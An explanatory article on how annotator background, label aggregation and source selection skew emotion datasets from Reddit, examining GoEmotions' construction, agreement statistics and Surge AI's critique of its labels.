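# Annotator Background and Demographic Bias in Emotion Datasets Labelled from Reddit

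## What an emotion label records

An emotion dataset is a collection of texts in which people have labelled the emotions each text expresses. Developers use these datasets to train emotion classifiers, software that assigns one or more emotions to new sentences. The best-known emotion dataset built from Reddit is Google's GoEmotions (2020), which contains about 58,000 English comments labelled by annotators in India. One comment, "hell yeah my brother", is labelled as annoyance. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed a sample of the dataset in 2022 and thought the right label was approval or excitement.

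Most readers would probably agree with Surge AI here, but someone could type those four words to a friend who has just found a job or sarcastically to a stranger with a silly opinion, and the words alone do not show which. The question "which emotion is this?" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the emotion a reader thinks the writer is expressing, the emotion the writer would say the comment expresses, or the emotion a person feels on reading it.

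Labelling mistakes carry over into products trained on the data. Google's blog post about the dataset, *GoEmotions* (Alon and Ko, 2021), lists empathetic chatbots, the detection of harmful online behaviour and customer support as applications. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds deception detection and therapeutic chatbots, where misreading a user may cause real harm. A moderation filter that has learned to classify friendly swearing as annoyance will flag people who swear at their friends.

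### Perceived, self-reported and felt

Perceived emotion is the emotion a reader thinks the writer is expressing. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset of the same name, asked annotators to identify the emotions expressed by the writer and to select only those they were reasonably confident about, so each label records a stranger's inference. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a public competition on emotion detection in more than 30 languages, defines its target as the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt. Crowd-labelled datasets mostly collect perceived emotion because strangers can supply it quickly and in bulk.

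Self-reported emotion is what the writer says the text expresses, so only the writer can supply it. Li and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States, who labelled their own posts using the GoEmotions list of emotions. One participant introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post as love, excitement and optimism, but outside annotators' labels matched the participant's poorly. The paper also gives the example "I love morning classes", which can express joy or annoyance depending on the student.

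Felt response is the emotion that a text or situation arouses in the person reading about it. For *Persona-E²* (2026), 36 annotators read descriptions of events and answered the question "How would you feel when reading this event?" The reader's emotion can differ greatly from the writer's. *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022) quotes the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final", which is good news, bad news or no news depending on the reader, while the journalist may have felt nothing. The choice of question also affects how well annotators agree. In *EmoBank* (2022), annotators labelled the same texts for the writer's emotion and for the reader's, and agreed better about the reader's.

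*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) compares the emotions readers perceive in a post with those the writer reports. The study collected 7,200 posts with images from their writers, then had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. It measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader names an emotion the writer did not or misses one the writer did. Individual readers scored 0.47 against the writers and 0.57 against each other. For joy, the scores were 0.58 and 0.82. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the writer only to 0.48. Extra votes seem to bring a label closer to what readers typically think, but hardly any closer to what the writer meant.

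Writers can also misreport their own emotions. Li and colleagues found some self-reported labels that looked spurious, but kept them because no one except the writer could check. GoEmotions labels record the emotion readers perceive, which is different from the emotion a writer reports. A label in GoEmotions can therefore be correct only according to a particular set of readers, whom someone has to choose.

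### From several votes to one label

In crowd labelling, a developer distributes thousands of texts among paid annotators, who each pick emotions from a fixed list. Several people label each text, since one person may make a mistake or hold an unusual view. The developer then aggregates their answers into one result, usually by majority vote or by requiring a minimum number of votes for a label.

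Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives a real case from GoEmotions. The comment was "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and five annotators read it five ways:

| Annotator | Emotions chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | excitement, joy |
| 2 | approval, relief |
| 3 | admiration |
| 4 | gratitude |
| 5 | approval, desire |

The aggregated version of the dataset keeps an emotion only if at least two annotators chose it. In this example only approval remains, although three of the five annotators did not choose it. The row no longer records that anyone chose relief or gratitude, so a classifier trained on it learns only approval.

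Other rules for combining ratings can produce different labels. Muhammad and colleagues had annotators rate each emotion's strength from 0 to 3, and counted it as present if at least two annotators rated it above zero and the average rating exceeded 0.5. Suppose that two of five annotators give anger a 1 and the rest give it a 0. The average is 0.4, so anger is counted as absent. If one of the two had given it a 2, the average would be 0.6 and anger would be counted as present, even though the same number of annotators saw anger in the text.

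Some datasets, including GoEmotions, also keep annotator-level labels, which record each annotator's choices with an identifier. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows that without these labels, even the share of votes for each emotion doesn't reveal whether one annotator saw two emotions or different annotators saw different ones. Suppose two of three annotators choose fear and one chooses anticipation. The vote shares are the same whether the vote for anticipation came from someone who also chose fear, having seen both emotions in the passage, or from the third annotator, who saw anticipation instead of fear.

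Researchers can also use annotator identifiers to find individual labelling habits. Öhman and colleagues compared each GoEmotions annotator with others who had labelled the same comments. Most stayed near the average number of emotions per comment, but one chose almost two more than the rest. To test whether people of different backgrounds label differently, researchers need both the identifiers and a record of the annotators' backgrounds.

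### Cohen's kappa

The usual check on a set of labels is whether annotators agree, and a plain percentage is misleading for this because most emotions are absent from most texts. Two people who rarely tick "anger" will agree on nearly every comment simply by leaving the box empty. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

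κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses the label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the annotators disagree systematically.

Take an invented case. Two annotators read the same 100 comments, each marks 10 as anger, and they coincide on 5.

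- They agree on 5 comments that are anger and on 85 that are not, so Pₒ = 0.90.
- By chance, both would say "anger" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say "not anger" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Pₑ = 0.82.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

So 90% agreement gives only a middling kappa. If the annotators had marked just one comment in common, they would still have agreed on 82 of the 100, and kappa would have been 0. Kappa also depends on how common the emotion is. If each annotator had marked 50 comments, 45 of them in common, agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Low kappa values for rare emotions therefore need some care in interpretation.

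In GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues report a kappa between annotators of 0.749 for gratitude, 0.307 for anger and 0.095 for grief. Gratitude usually comes with the word "thanks", whereas grief is rare and often implicit. Li and colleagues compared annotators' majority vote with the writers' own labels and found kappas between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which studies customer-service conversations, reports similarly weak agreement between participants and outside annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.21.

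Annotators with a high kappa are consistent but may still be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree while misreading a text in the same way. For example, three people who all take "hell yeah" for a complaint agree perfectly. James makes a related point that groups of similar experts may score well on agreement precisely because they share a bias. This is a serious limitation for an annotator pool from a single country, because agreement within the pool does not show how anyone outside it would read the text.

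### Three kinds of skew

A **label error** is a label that the annotator would withdraw if they understood the text and the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and interface problems as causes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for finding such errors, though for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They still accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons (89%).

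In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and were asked whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, apparently mistaking cents for dollars, and later withdrew the answer. Another withdrew the answer that the text rules out $5, although two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable, so even with a strict test it can be slightly unclear what counts as an error.

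Surge AI found "hell yeah my brother" labelled as annoyance and "These 2 are repulsive little kids" labelled as approval. Both labels look like errors. But Surge AI asked its own workers about these comments, not the people who had chosen the labels, so we can only infer that the labels are errors, though the inference is fairly safe for the second comment.

**Human label variation** is the disagreement that remains among competent annotators who understand the text and the task. Barbara Plank introduced the term in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), preferring "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. Relief and gratitude are both sensible readings of the comment about waiting since September. Variation becomes a skew when all the annotators come from one group. If only Italians label the World Cup headline for felt response, the dataset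 will record joy with a high kappa, without any annotator making a mistake. The same can happen with perceived emotion. If older readers take "OK." as neutral and younger readers take its full stop as a sign of annoyance, annotators from only one age group would label it consistently and miss the other reading.

An **unrepresentative source** of texts can also skew a dataset, even when every label is correct. Demszky and colleagues list the words most strongly associated with each emotion in GoEmotions, and only "died" and "rip" pass their threshold for grief. People on a public forum use roughly these words to mark the death of someone they may never have met. A widow writing to her doctor would probably express grief differently, and a classifier trained on Reddit comments has had little chance to learn how. Rarity adds to the problem, since admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief in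 the dataset.

Annotator errors, a narrow annotator pool and the source of the texts are worth distinguishing mainly because they need different remedies. Retraining annotators can reduce errors, but a narrow pool requires recruiting different people, and neither step changes where the texts came from. Harvey and colleagues distinguish a further problem, easily mistaken for carelessness, in which the text sometimes doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. GoEmotions annotators saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which even a skilled annotator cannot reconstruct.

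### Nationality, culture, language variety and platform

Descriptions of who labelled a dataset often give the annotators' country but not their culture, language variety or familiarity with the website the text came from. Nationality is easy to record, and crowdwork sites let researchers filter by it. Most countries contain several cultures, each with its own shared habits and expectations, such as how openly people show anger to strangers. A language variety is the form of a language that a region or group uses, such as Indian English or African American Vernacular English. People of any nationality can become familiar with a website by spending time on it.

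Researchers often conflate culture with language or nationality. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on culture in language technology, found that 72.8% of papers use language as their main stand-in for culture and 22.2% use a country or region, though the resulting groups often contain several cultures. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) selected annotators by nationality, then asked them which culture they knew best and checked that the answer matched. This is more careful than most studies, but it excludes anyone whose nationality doesn't match the culture they know best.

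Surge AI's examples show why the distinction matters, although the company attributes much of the problem to the annotators being from India. Understanding "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" takes some knowledge of American politics. "Hell yeah" is an idiom that is more common in some varieties of English than in others. The comment "his traps hide the fucking sun" comes from a subreddit (a topic forum within Reddit) about bodybuilding, where "traps" are the trapezius muscles. An Indian weightlifter who reads the forum would understand that comment better than many Americans would.

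The traits can be recorded separately. *GENDIS* (2026) is a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three nationals of each country labelled that country's comments and answered a questionnaire about their languages and their familiarity with local social media. The Indian team reported English, Hindi and Bengali, with partial knowledge of other Indian languages. The documentation describes only whole teams because, with so few people, details about individuals could have identified them.

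GoEmotions describes its annotators as native English speakers from India. This description doesn't specify which varieties of English they read easily or whether any of them had ever used Reddit.

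## How GoEmotions was made and who labelled it

### From Reddit to 315,000 candidate comments

The annotators never saw most Reddit comments. Demszky and colleagues started with a public archive of comments from 2005, when Reddit opened, to January 2019. They kept subreddits with at least 10,000 comments and removed deleted and non-English comments. Reddit's users lean young and male and its language is often offensive, so the team filtered further, hoping to support "broadly representative" emotion models. Most of these filters relied on someone's judgment about language or emotion, usually the research team's.

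The team first filtered the data for profanity. It compiled its own lists of offensive or adult words, milder vulgar words, identity terms and religious terms. It removed subreddits marked as unsafe for work and those where at least 10% of comments contained words from the offensive or vulgar lists. From the remaining subreddits it deleted every comment with an offensive or adult word, but it kept the vulgar ones as "central to learning about negative emotions". The team had to decide which swearwords were merely vulgar, a judgement that differs between countries and even between groups of friends. Its reason for keeping them also treats swearing as a sign of negative emotion, which overlooks people who swear because they are pleased.

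Team members then read comments that contained identity terms and removed those they found offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability, "to the best of our judgment". The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers or how often they agreed. As in other labelling tasks, reviewers could mistake a gay man's joke about himself for a stranger's insult.

The team then kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens, where a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark. The median length was 12 tokens, and the team capped the number of comments at every other length at the number with 12. This filter favours emotions that people express in a sentence, since someone describing a bereavement usually needs more than 30 tokens. It also keeps four-word replies, which often make little sense without the comment above them.

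For the next two steps, the team used a pilot model, an early emotion classifier trained on 2,200 labelled comments that the researchers had reviewed. The model predicted the emotions in each comment, and the team sorted these predictions into positive, negative, ambiguous (surprise, for example) and neutral. The team kept a subreddit only if at most 30% of its comments were neutral and at least 20% fell into each of the other groups. Before filtering, the average subreddit was 41% positive and 19% negative, so it would have fallen just short of the 20% minimum for negative comments. After filtering, the averages were 35% positive and 27% negative. At least by the pilot model's predictions, GoEmotions comes from a noticeably more negative part of Reddit than the whole.

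The team also used the pilot model's guesses to balance the emotions, capping each predicted emotion at the median count across emotions. As an invented example, suppose the median was 20,000 comments. If the model had assigned gratitude to 100,000 comments, only 20,000 of them would be kept, whereas all of the 5,000 it had assigned to fear would stay. A comment's chance of inclusion therefore depended on a guess, and many of the guesses must have been wrong. Even the classifier that the team trained on the finished data, with about 20 times as many examples, reached an average F1 of only 0.46 and scored zero on grief. If the pilot model mistook friendly swearing for anger, those comments counted towards the anger cap and displaced comments by people who were really angry.

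The team applied a final cap to stop popular subreddits from dominating, limiting each to the median subreddit's comment count. This was a choice to favour representing Reddit's communities over representing its users. The process left 315,000 comments from 482 subreddits. The team sampled from these at random, and the finished dataset holds 58,009 comments, fewer than one in five.

### Choosing the 27 emotions

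The team also selected which emotions to include. It started with those that the psychologists Alan Cowen, who co-wrote the GoEmotions paper, and Dacher Keltner had identified in people's responses to short videos. In two pilot rounds, annotators labelled 3,000 and then 2,000 comments, and they could type in any emotion they thought was missing. The team dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness because annotators seldom chose them or could not agree on them. It added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse. Alon and Ko wrote in their blog post for Google that 56 categories were considered during the process.

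Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that this process partly explains the agreement in the final data. An emotion that annotators disagreed about was less likely to stay on the list, so the published figures cover only the emotions that were kept. The selection was not very strict, though. Pride, relief and realization were all added during the pilots and ended with a kappa below 0.2. The paper doesn't give the nationality of the pilot annotators. If they were also Indian, the list may partly reflect which emotions Indian readers find easy to tell apart in Reddit comments.

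### What the annotators saw

Three annotators labelled each comment. If no two of them agreed on a label, two more annotators labelled it. They used a table that gave a definition and a few example texts for each of 27 emotions and neutral. The table defined approval as having or expressing a favourable opinion, and annoyance as mild anger or irritation. It also showed an emoji for emotions that had an obvious one. Annotators could choose several emotions, but 83% of comments ended up with a single label.

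Annotators had instructions to choose neutral if they weren't certain that the writer was expressing any emotion. Neutral makes up 26% of all labels, but the data don't show whether an annotator saw no emotion in a comment, such as "the train leaves at six", or was unsure, perhaps because they had missed a joke.

Annotators could also tick a box for comments that were especially unclear or difficult, and did so for only 1.6% of the data. That is surprisingly little for isolated comments full of slang, but people who misread an idiom often don't know it. An annotator who takes "traps" to mean snares may be puzzled enough to tick the box, while one who reads "hell yeah" as irritation has no reason to, because that reading is coherent.

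Annotators saw only the text of each comment, without its author, subreddit or thread. The team replaced people's names and religious terms with placeholders only in the released version, so the annotators saw these words but the classifier did not. An annotator who recognised a politician's name could use that knowledge to interpret the comment, but their opinion of the politician could also influence the label. The classifier has to learn that label without seeing the name.

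The files that Demszky and colleagues released include each comment's subreddit, its time of posting and the identifier of the comment it replied to. Anyone who downloads them can find out that the remark about traps came from a bodybuilding forum, but the person who labelled it could not.

### The 82 annotators

The GoEmotions paper describes its 82 annotators only as native English speakers from India. It doesn't report their age, gender, education, region or other languages, or whether they had used Reddit. It also doesn't explain how the team established that they were native speakers, which matters because many people in India use English alongside other languages. The released files include each commenter's Reddit username but identify annotators only by number, so researchers can't test whether age, region or unfamiliarity with Reddit affected the labels.

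Later descriptions add little that is reliable. In *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) say the annotators came from a crowdwork platform, but they cite no source and, in the same passage, present GoEmotions as a dataset related to hate speech. They also report between 1 and 16 annotations per comment, without explaining why the original paper gives three or five. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, gives the number of annotators as three, which would mean that three people read all 58,009 comments. Its author presumably confused the number of annotators per comment with the total number of annotators.

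The work was also very unevenly divided. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a study of how to train classifiers on conflicting labels, reports that the average annotator labelled about 2,371 of the 54,263 comments on which at least two annotators agreed, with a standard deviation of 2,180. A spread that wide means that some people labelled many thousands of comments and others rather few. The work was as concentrated as if about 44 equally busy annotators had done it. This figure comes from the formula N / (1 + c²), where N is the number of annotators and c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which gives 82 / (1 + 0.92²). The busiest annotators therefore had much more influence on the labels than the rest, whatever variety there was among the 82.

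### How well they agreed

At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, and at least three did for 31%. Agreement between two annotators is an easy standard to meet, though Alon and Ko present the 94% as a sign of high agreement. A comment meets the standard if any two annotators share a label, whatever else they chose. The comment about waiting since September meets it because two annotators chose approval.

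The extra annotators also push the figure up, because five people form ten pairs while three people form only three, which makes a match much more likely. If annotators picked one of the 28 options at random, at least two would match about 10% of the time among three people and nearly a third of the time among five. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports an average of 3.58 annotators for the comments that passed. If each comment had either three or five, then about 29% had five, which means no two of their first three annotators had chosen the same label. (That mix would also produce the reported standard deviation of 0.91.) At least two of the original three annotators would then have shared a label for only about 66% of the whole dataset.

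Agreement between annotators looks weaker when measured by kappa, which allows for chance. Different people labelled different comments, so to calculate kappa, Demszky and colleagues randomly chose two annotators' answers for each comment and compared the two resulting sets.

| Emotion | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| gratitude | 0.749 |
| love | 0.555 |
| amusement | 0.474 |
| fear | 0.394 |
| anger | 0.307 |
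| excitement | 0.222 |
| annoyance | 0.192 |
| approval | 0.187 |
| grief | 0.095 |

The median agreement between raters across the 27 emotions is 0.25. Only gratitude and love exceed 0.5, and eight emotions fall below 0.2. Some of the low values are due to rarity, but the paper mentions annoyance as a frequent emotion with weak agreement. Annoyance and approval, the two labels in dispute for "hell yeah my brother", are among the emotions that raters agreed on less even within the Indian pool.

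"GoEmotions: A Dataset of Fine-Grained Emotions" uses the correlation between each annotator's choices and the average of the other annotators' choices in preference to kappa. The correlation ranges from 0.162 for grief to 0.645 for gratitude and ranks the emotions in much the same order as kappa.

### What agreement inside one pool can't reveal

These figures all compare Indian annotators with one another. They can show that individuals differ, but an interpretation that most of the annotators share will look like a good label.

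Take an invented comment that 60% of one pool would read as annoyance, but only 10% of another pool would. Three annotators from a pool label it, and the label stands if at least two of them choose it. If p is the share of the pool that sees annoyance, the chance that the label stands is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the chance of exactly two votes and the second is the chance of three.

- For the first pool, p = 0.6, which gives 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, or about 65%.
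- For the second pool, p = 0.1, which gives 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or about 3%.

Under the same rule, the same comment would usually be labelled as annoyance in one dataset and almost never in the other. Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't remove this difference. With 15 annotators and a majority vote, the first pool would choose annoyance about 79% of the time, and the second almost never would.

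A bias of this kind wouldn't necessarily lower kappa either. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 10 are plainly annoyed, 10 are friendly swearing and 80 are neither. Annotators in pool A can't tell friendly swearing from annoyance, so each of them marks comments of both kinds as annoyed with a probability of 0.9. Annotators in pool B mark only the annoyed comments, with the same probability. Nobody marks the other 80.

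| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of comments marked as annoyance | 18% | 9% |
| Observed agreement between two annotators | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.705 | 0.836 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Pool A misreads friendly swearing nearly every time, but its kappa is almost the same as pool B's, so someone who saw only pool A's figures would have no reason to suspect a problem.

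A classifier's test score also can't reveal a bias that the annotators share. Demszky and colleagues split the data at random, using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test, so the same pool of annotators labelled both the training and test data. If a pool mislabelled friendly swearing as annoyance, a classifier trained on its labels would score higher on the test by repeating the mistake. The paper's experiments on other emotion datasets don't show whether the GoEmotions labels are biased either, because the team retrained the classifier on each dataset's own labels before testing it.

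The paper's most elaborate check is a method called principal preserved component analysis, or PPCA. It starts from two tables of ratings for the same items, with a row for each comment and a column for each emotion. It then looks for combinations of emotions whose ratings rise and fall together in both tables. If X and Y are the two tables, these combinations are the eigenvectors of

XᵀY + YᵀX

which are the directions along which the two sets of ratings vary together most strongly. The team set one annotator aside at a time, split the remaining ratings for each comment randomly into two halves, found the shared combinations and checked whether the absent annotator's ratings followed them. All 27 dimensions passed with very small p-values. This is decent evidence that the annotators used the 27 emotions as distinct categories and did not, say, treat joy and excitement as synonyms. But X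 and Y both came from India, so any habit common to the pool was present in both halves.

### The footnote about Indian and American speakers

The same method can compare two countries, and the paper's defence of its annotator pool rests on a study that did this. The defence is a single footnote. It cites work by Cowen and others as finding that the emotion judgments of Indian and US English speakers "largely occupy the same dimensions". The footnote stops there, and a reader has to supply the remaining steps:

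1. Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions in the material that Cowen's team studied.
2. What holds for that material also holds for written comments.
3. People who share dimensions give the same labels to the same comment.
4. Indian annotators therefore label Reddit comments much as American annotators would.

*The Primacy of Categories in the Recognition of 12 Emotions in Speech Prosody* (Cowen, Laukka and colleagues, 2019) examined how people recognise emotion from prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and loudness of a voice as distinct from the words. American and Indian participants heard 2,519 recordings by 100 actors from five cultures. Some judged which emotion each recording conveyed, and others judged broader qualities such as how pleasant the feeling was. Out of 30 emotion categories, the study found at least 12 distinct kinds of emotion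 that listeners in both countries recognised. Specific categories such as awe accounted for people's judgments better than the broader qualities did.

This substantial study supports the claim about shared dimensions in speech, but culture makes a difference even for voices. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, reports that many studies have found an in-group advantage, meaning that people recognise emotion better in voices from their own group. It also describes an analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech, in which the speaker's country and language substantially affected how intended emotions corresponded to sounds. These findings are compatible with Cowen's, because listeners in two countries can have the same categories and still differ in how accurately they apply them to a particular voice.

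The inference from speech to writing is much weaker. Someone who hears "hell yeah my brother" shouted can judge the emotion largely from the tone of voice, but a reader has to know the idiom. Surge AI described difficulties in GoEmotions with slang, American politics and the jargon of particular forums, which a study of tone of voice can't measure. Demszky and colleagues write that they knew of no work identifying the main categories of emotion that people recognise in text, so they assumed that categories from video and speech would carry over. The 12 kinds of emotion found in speech are also too few to support all of the distinctions among the 27 in text.

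Even if the dimensions do carry over to text, two pools of annotators could still label the same comments differently. Suppose the second pool is more cautious and chooses neutral more often, so that every emotion gets exactly half as many votes on every comment as in the first pool. Then Y = X/2, and the expression above becomes XᵀX. Its eigenvectors are the same as if the first pool had been compared with itself, so PPCA would show every dimension as perfectly preserved. Now suppose 90%, 70% and 60% of the first pool read three comments as annoyance. In the second pool, the shares are 45%, 35% and 30%. A majority vote would label all three comments as annoyance in the first pool and none in the second, even though both pools rank them in the same order.

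A high correlation can also hide consistent disagreement about one kind of comment. Suppose one pool of annotators labels 200 of 1,000 comments as annoyance, and another labels the same ones except for the 20 that contain friendly swearing. The correlation between the two sets of labels is 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent, even though the pools disagree on every comment with friendly swearing.

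Shared dimensions make it unlikely that Indian and American readers have quite different ideas of what anger or gratitude is, and for a comment like "thank you so much" that may be all an annotator needs. They are weak evidence about comments whose label depends on background knowledge. There is some direct evidence that emotion labels for written text differ between countries. *CULEMO* (2025) collected labels from native speakers in six countries, and the majority labels from India and Germany matched on only 29% of items, the lowest figure for any pair, although language differences may account for part of the disagreement.

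### The authors' disclaimer

Demszky and colleagues are more cautious at the end of the paper than in the footnote. They write that the dataset "contains biases and is not representative of global diversity". They list several possible sources of bias: Reddit and its users, the word lists used for filtering, unconscious bias in the review of identity comments, and the fact that all annotators were native English speakers from India. They write that all these "likely affect labeling, precision, and recall for a trained model". They also note that the pilot model was trained on examples the research team had reviewed.

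The two positions are hard to reconcile fully. If Indian and American readers label comments alike, the annotators' nationality should have little effect on a trained model, but according to the disclaimer it probably does have an effect. The disclaimer seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on extending results from speech to text. However, it gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect, so a developer can't use it to correct for that effect.

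The warning also does not reach everyone who uses the data. The dataset's online repository repeats it, and Hugging Face quotes most of it, next to the mistaken count of three annotators. But Alon and Ko's 2021 blog post, which introduced GoEmotions to a wider audience, discusses the skew among Reddit's users but not where the annotators came from.

In their conclusion, Demszky and colleagues leave the "cross-cultural robustness of emotion ratings" to future work. To test it, researchers would give the same comments and instructions to annotators from another country and compare the labels for each comment.

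## Mistakes versus different readings

In July 2022 Surge AI published the best-known criticism of the GoEmotions labels. It asked its own workers whether the existing labels on 1,000 random comments from the dataset were reasonably accurate. It found "strong errors" in 308 of them and concluded that 30% of the dataset is severely mislabelled. It blamed the errors on the annotators seeing comments without context and being from India.

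Sampling error is a minor concern, because with 1,000 random comments the figure for the whole dataset is probably within three percentage points of Surge AI's. It is less clear what the workers were counting, because Surge AI doesn't report how many people judged each comment, how often they agreed, or how wrong a label had to be to count as a strong error. Some of the 308 may be mistakes that the original annotators would withdraw, while others may be readings that Surge AI's workers didn't share.

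Surge AI also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells data labelling. Its post advertises a team of native US English speakers who use Reddit heavily, and invites readers frustrated with their own data to get in touch. This doesn't make its examples wrong, and anyone can read and judge them. But the company picked them to make its case, so they are probably more clear-cut than most of the 308.

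### Five of the examples

"LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" is labelled anger, though people usually write this when their team wins or a friend gets good news. Surge AI thinks the annotators treated any profanity as negative, which would also explain why "daaaaaamn girl!" is labelled anger and "you almost blew my fucking mind there" is labelled annoyance. Together, the three labels look like a habit of reading profanity this way, although someone could shout the first phrase in a rage.

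The comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." has the label "love", though most readers will take it as sarcasm. People in India know as well as people in America that cold fast food is unpleasant, so this example is weak evidence that the annotators lacked knowledge of American culture. It looks more as if someone saw "yay" and "favorite" and didn't consider the rest of the comment.

"[NAME] wept" is labelled sadness. The released text hides the name, which Surge AI gives as Jesus. "Jesus wept" is a Bible verse that people also use as an exclamation of exasperation. The annotators saw the name, so the placeholder can't have misled them. But the exclamation is probably more common in Britain and Ireland than in the United States, so plenty of Americans might have chosen sadness too.

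"But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!" has the label neutral. "Orange man" is a nickname for Donald Trump, and writing "muh" for "my" mocks the person who supposedly talks that way. The writer is probably making fun of people who blame Trump for everything, but a reader has to know the nickname and notice the imitation to see this. Of the five comments, this one most clearly requires knowledge of American politics.

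"Hi dying, I'm dad!" is also labelled neutral. It is a stock joke in which someone says "I'm dying" and their father pretends that "dying" is their name. Surge AI thinks the right label is amusement. An annotator who understood the joke could still have chosen neutral, because a person who makes a pun isn't necessarily expressing an emotion.

Calling a neutral label a mistake needs extra caution. An annotator who didn't recognise "Orange man" and chose neutral because they were unsure was following the instructions, even if the label doesn't help a developer. Surge AI also doesn't say which emotion is right for "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!", which a supporter could write in excitement or an opponent could write as a joke.

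### What a reader would need to know

The examples differ in what would have helped the annotator.

| What would help | Comment | Label in GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of American or online usage | "But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!" | neutral |
| | "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" | neutral |
| | "[NAME] is bae, how dare you" | anger |
| | "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" | anger |
| | "Hi dying, I'm dad!" | neutral |
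| The surrounding conversation | "his traps hide the fucking sun" | neutral, anger |
| | "My man!" | neutral |
| | "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." | love |
| Neither | "These 2 are repulsive little kids" | approval |
| | "I wished my mom protected me from my grandma" | optimism |
| | "Hard to be sad these days when I got this guy with me" | sadness |

Some of these placements are debatable. Surge AI thinks the annotators didn't know the phrase "My man!", but even someone who knows it would need to see what came before to tell whether the writer is greeting, thanking or praising a person. The picture above the comment about traps would help almost anyone, including people who don't know bodybuilding terms.

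The last three comments are the hardest to explain by the annotators' nationality. They use ordinary words, and a native speaker of any variety of English would understand that the writer finds the children repulsive. Surge AI's only explanation for the "approval" label is a general complaint about how Google organised the work. Fatigue, a wrong click or a misread row in a table of 28 options could each have produced it.

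Haste could explain many of the other examples too. "I love when they send in the wrong meat" is labelled love, "What a joke" is labelled joy, and a sarcastic sentence that begins with "Yeah" is labelled approval. In most of the examples that Surge AI lists, the label matches a single emotional word or swearword rather than the whole sentence. An annotator who doesn't know an idiom might label it by its most emotional word, but so might a bored American annotator.

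Purely random slips are a less likely explanation, at least for the aggregated labels. Suppose each of three annotators slips on 10% of comments, and each slip lands on one of 27 wrong labels with equal probability. The chance that two of them land on the same wrong label is about

3 × 0.1² × (1/27) ≈ 0.001

or roughly one comment in 900. Even if they slipped half the time, fewer than 3% of comments would get a wrong label this way. If Surge AI sampled the aggregated labels, most of its 308 errors must therefore come from readings that several annotators shared, whether through haste, unfamiliarity or a real difference of interpretation. If it sampled individual annotators' choices, random slips could account for many more. Surge AI doesn't specify which it used.

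### Was nationality the cause?

Surge AI argues that Reddit centres on the United States and that annotators from India misread sarcasm, profanity and idioms because they didn't know American English or culture. The claim about Reddit is reasonable for the comments Surge AI quotes, several of which require knowledge of American politics or slang. But the dataset draws on 482 subreddits, and Surge AI doesn't estimate how many comments require such knowledge.

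Surge AI's claim about what the annotators knew is an inference from their nationality. Nobody tested whether they knew who Kamala Harris was, and the GoEmotions paper doesn't report whether they used Reddit. The paper describes them as native English speakers, but Surge AI calls them "non-fluent". Someone can be fluent in Indian English and not know what "bae" means, just as a fluent American may not understand a thread about cricket.

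Surge AI's relabelling does not show that unfamiliarity caused the errors, because it changed more than the annotators' background. The company chose native US English speakers who were also heavy users of social media, tested them on sarcasm, idioms, profanity and memes, and rechecked cases where its software disagreed with them. Any of these steps could improve the labels. A team of Indian Reddit users who had passed the same tests might have done just as well.

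The workers who judged the 1,000 comments could also see the existing labels, which may have affected their answers in either direction. They may have accepted a label such as "annoyance" as reasonable when they wouldn't have thought of it themselves, or they may have looked harder for faults because they had been asked to check someone else's work. Surge AI's figure therefore can't be read as the share of comments that Americans would have labelled differently if they had started from scratch.

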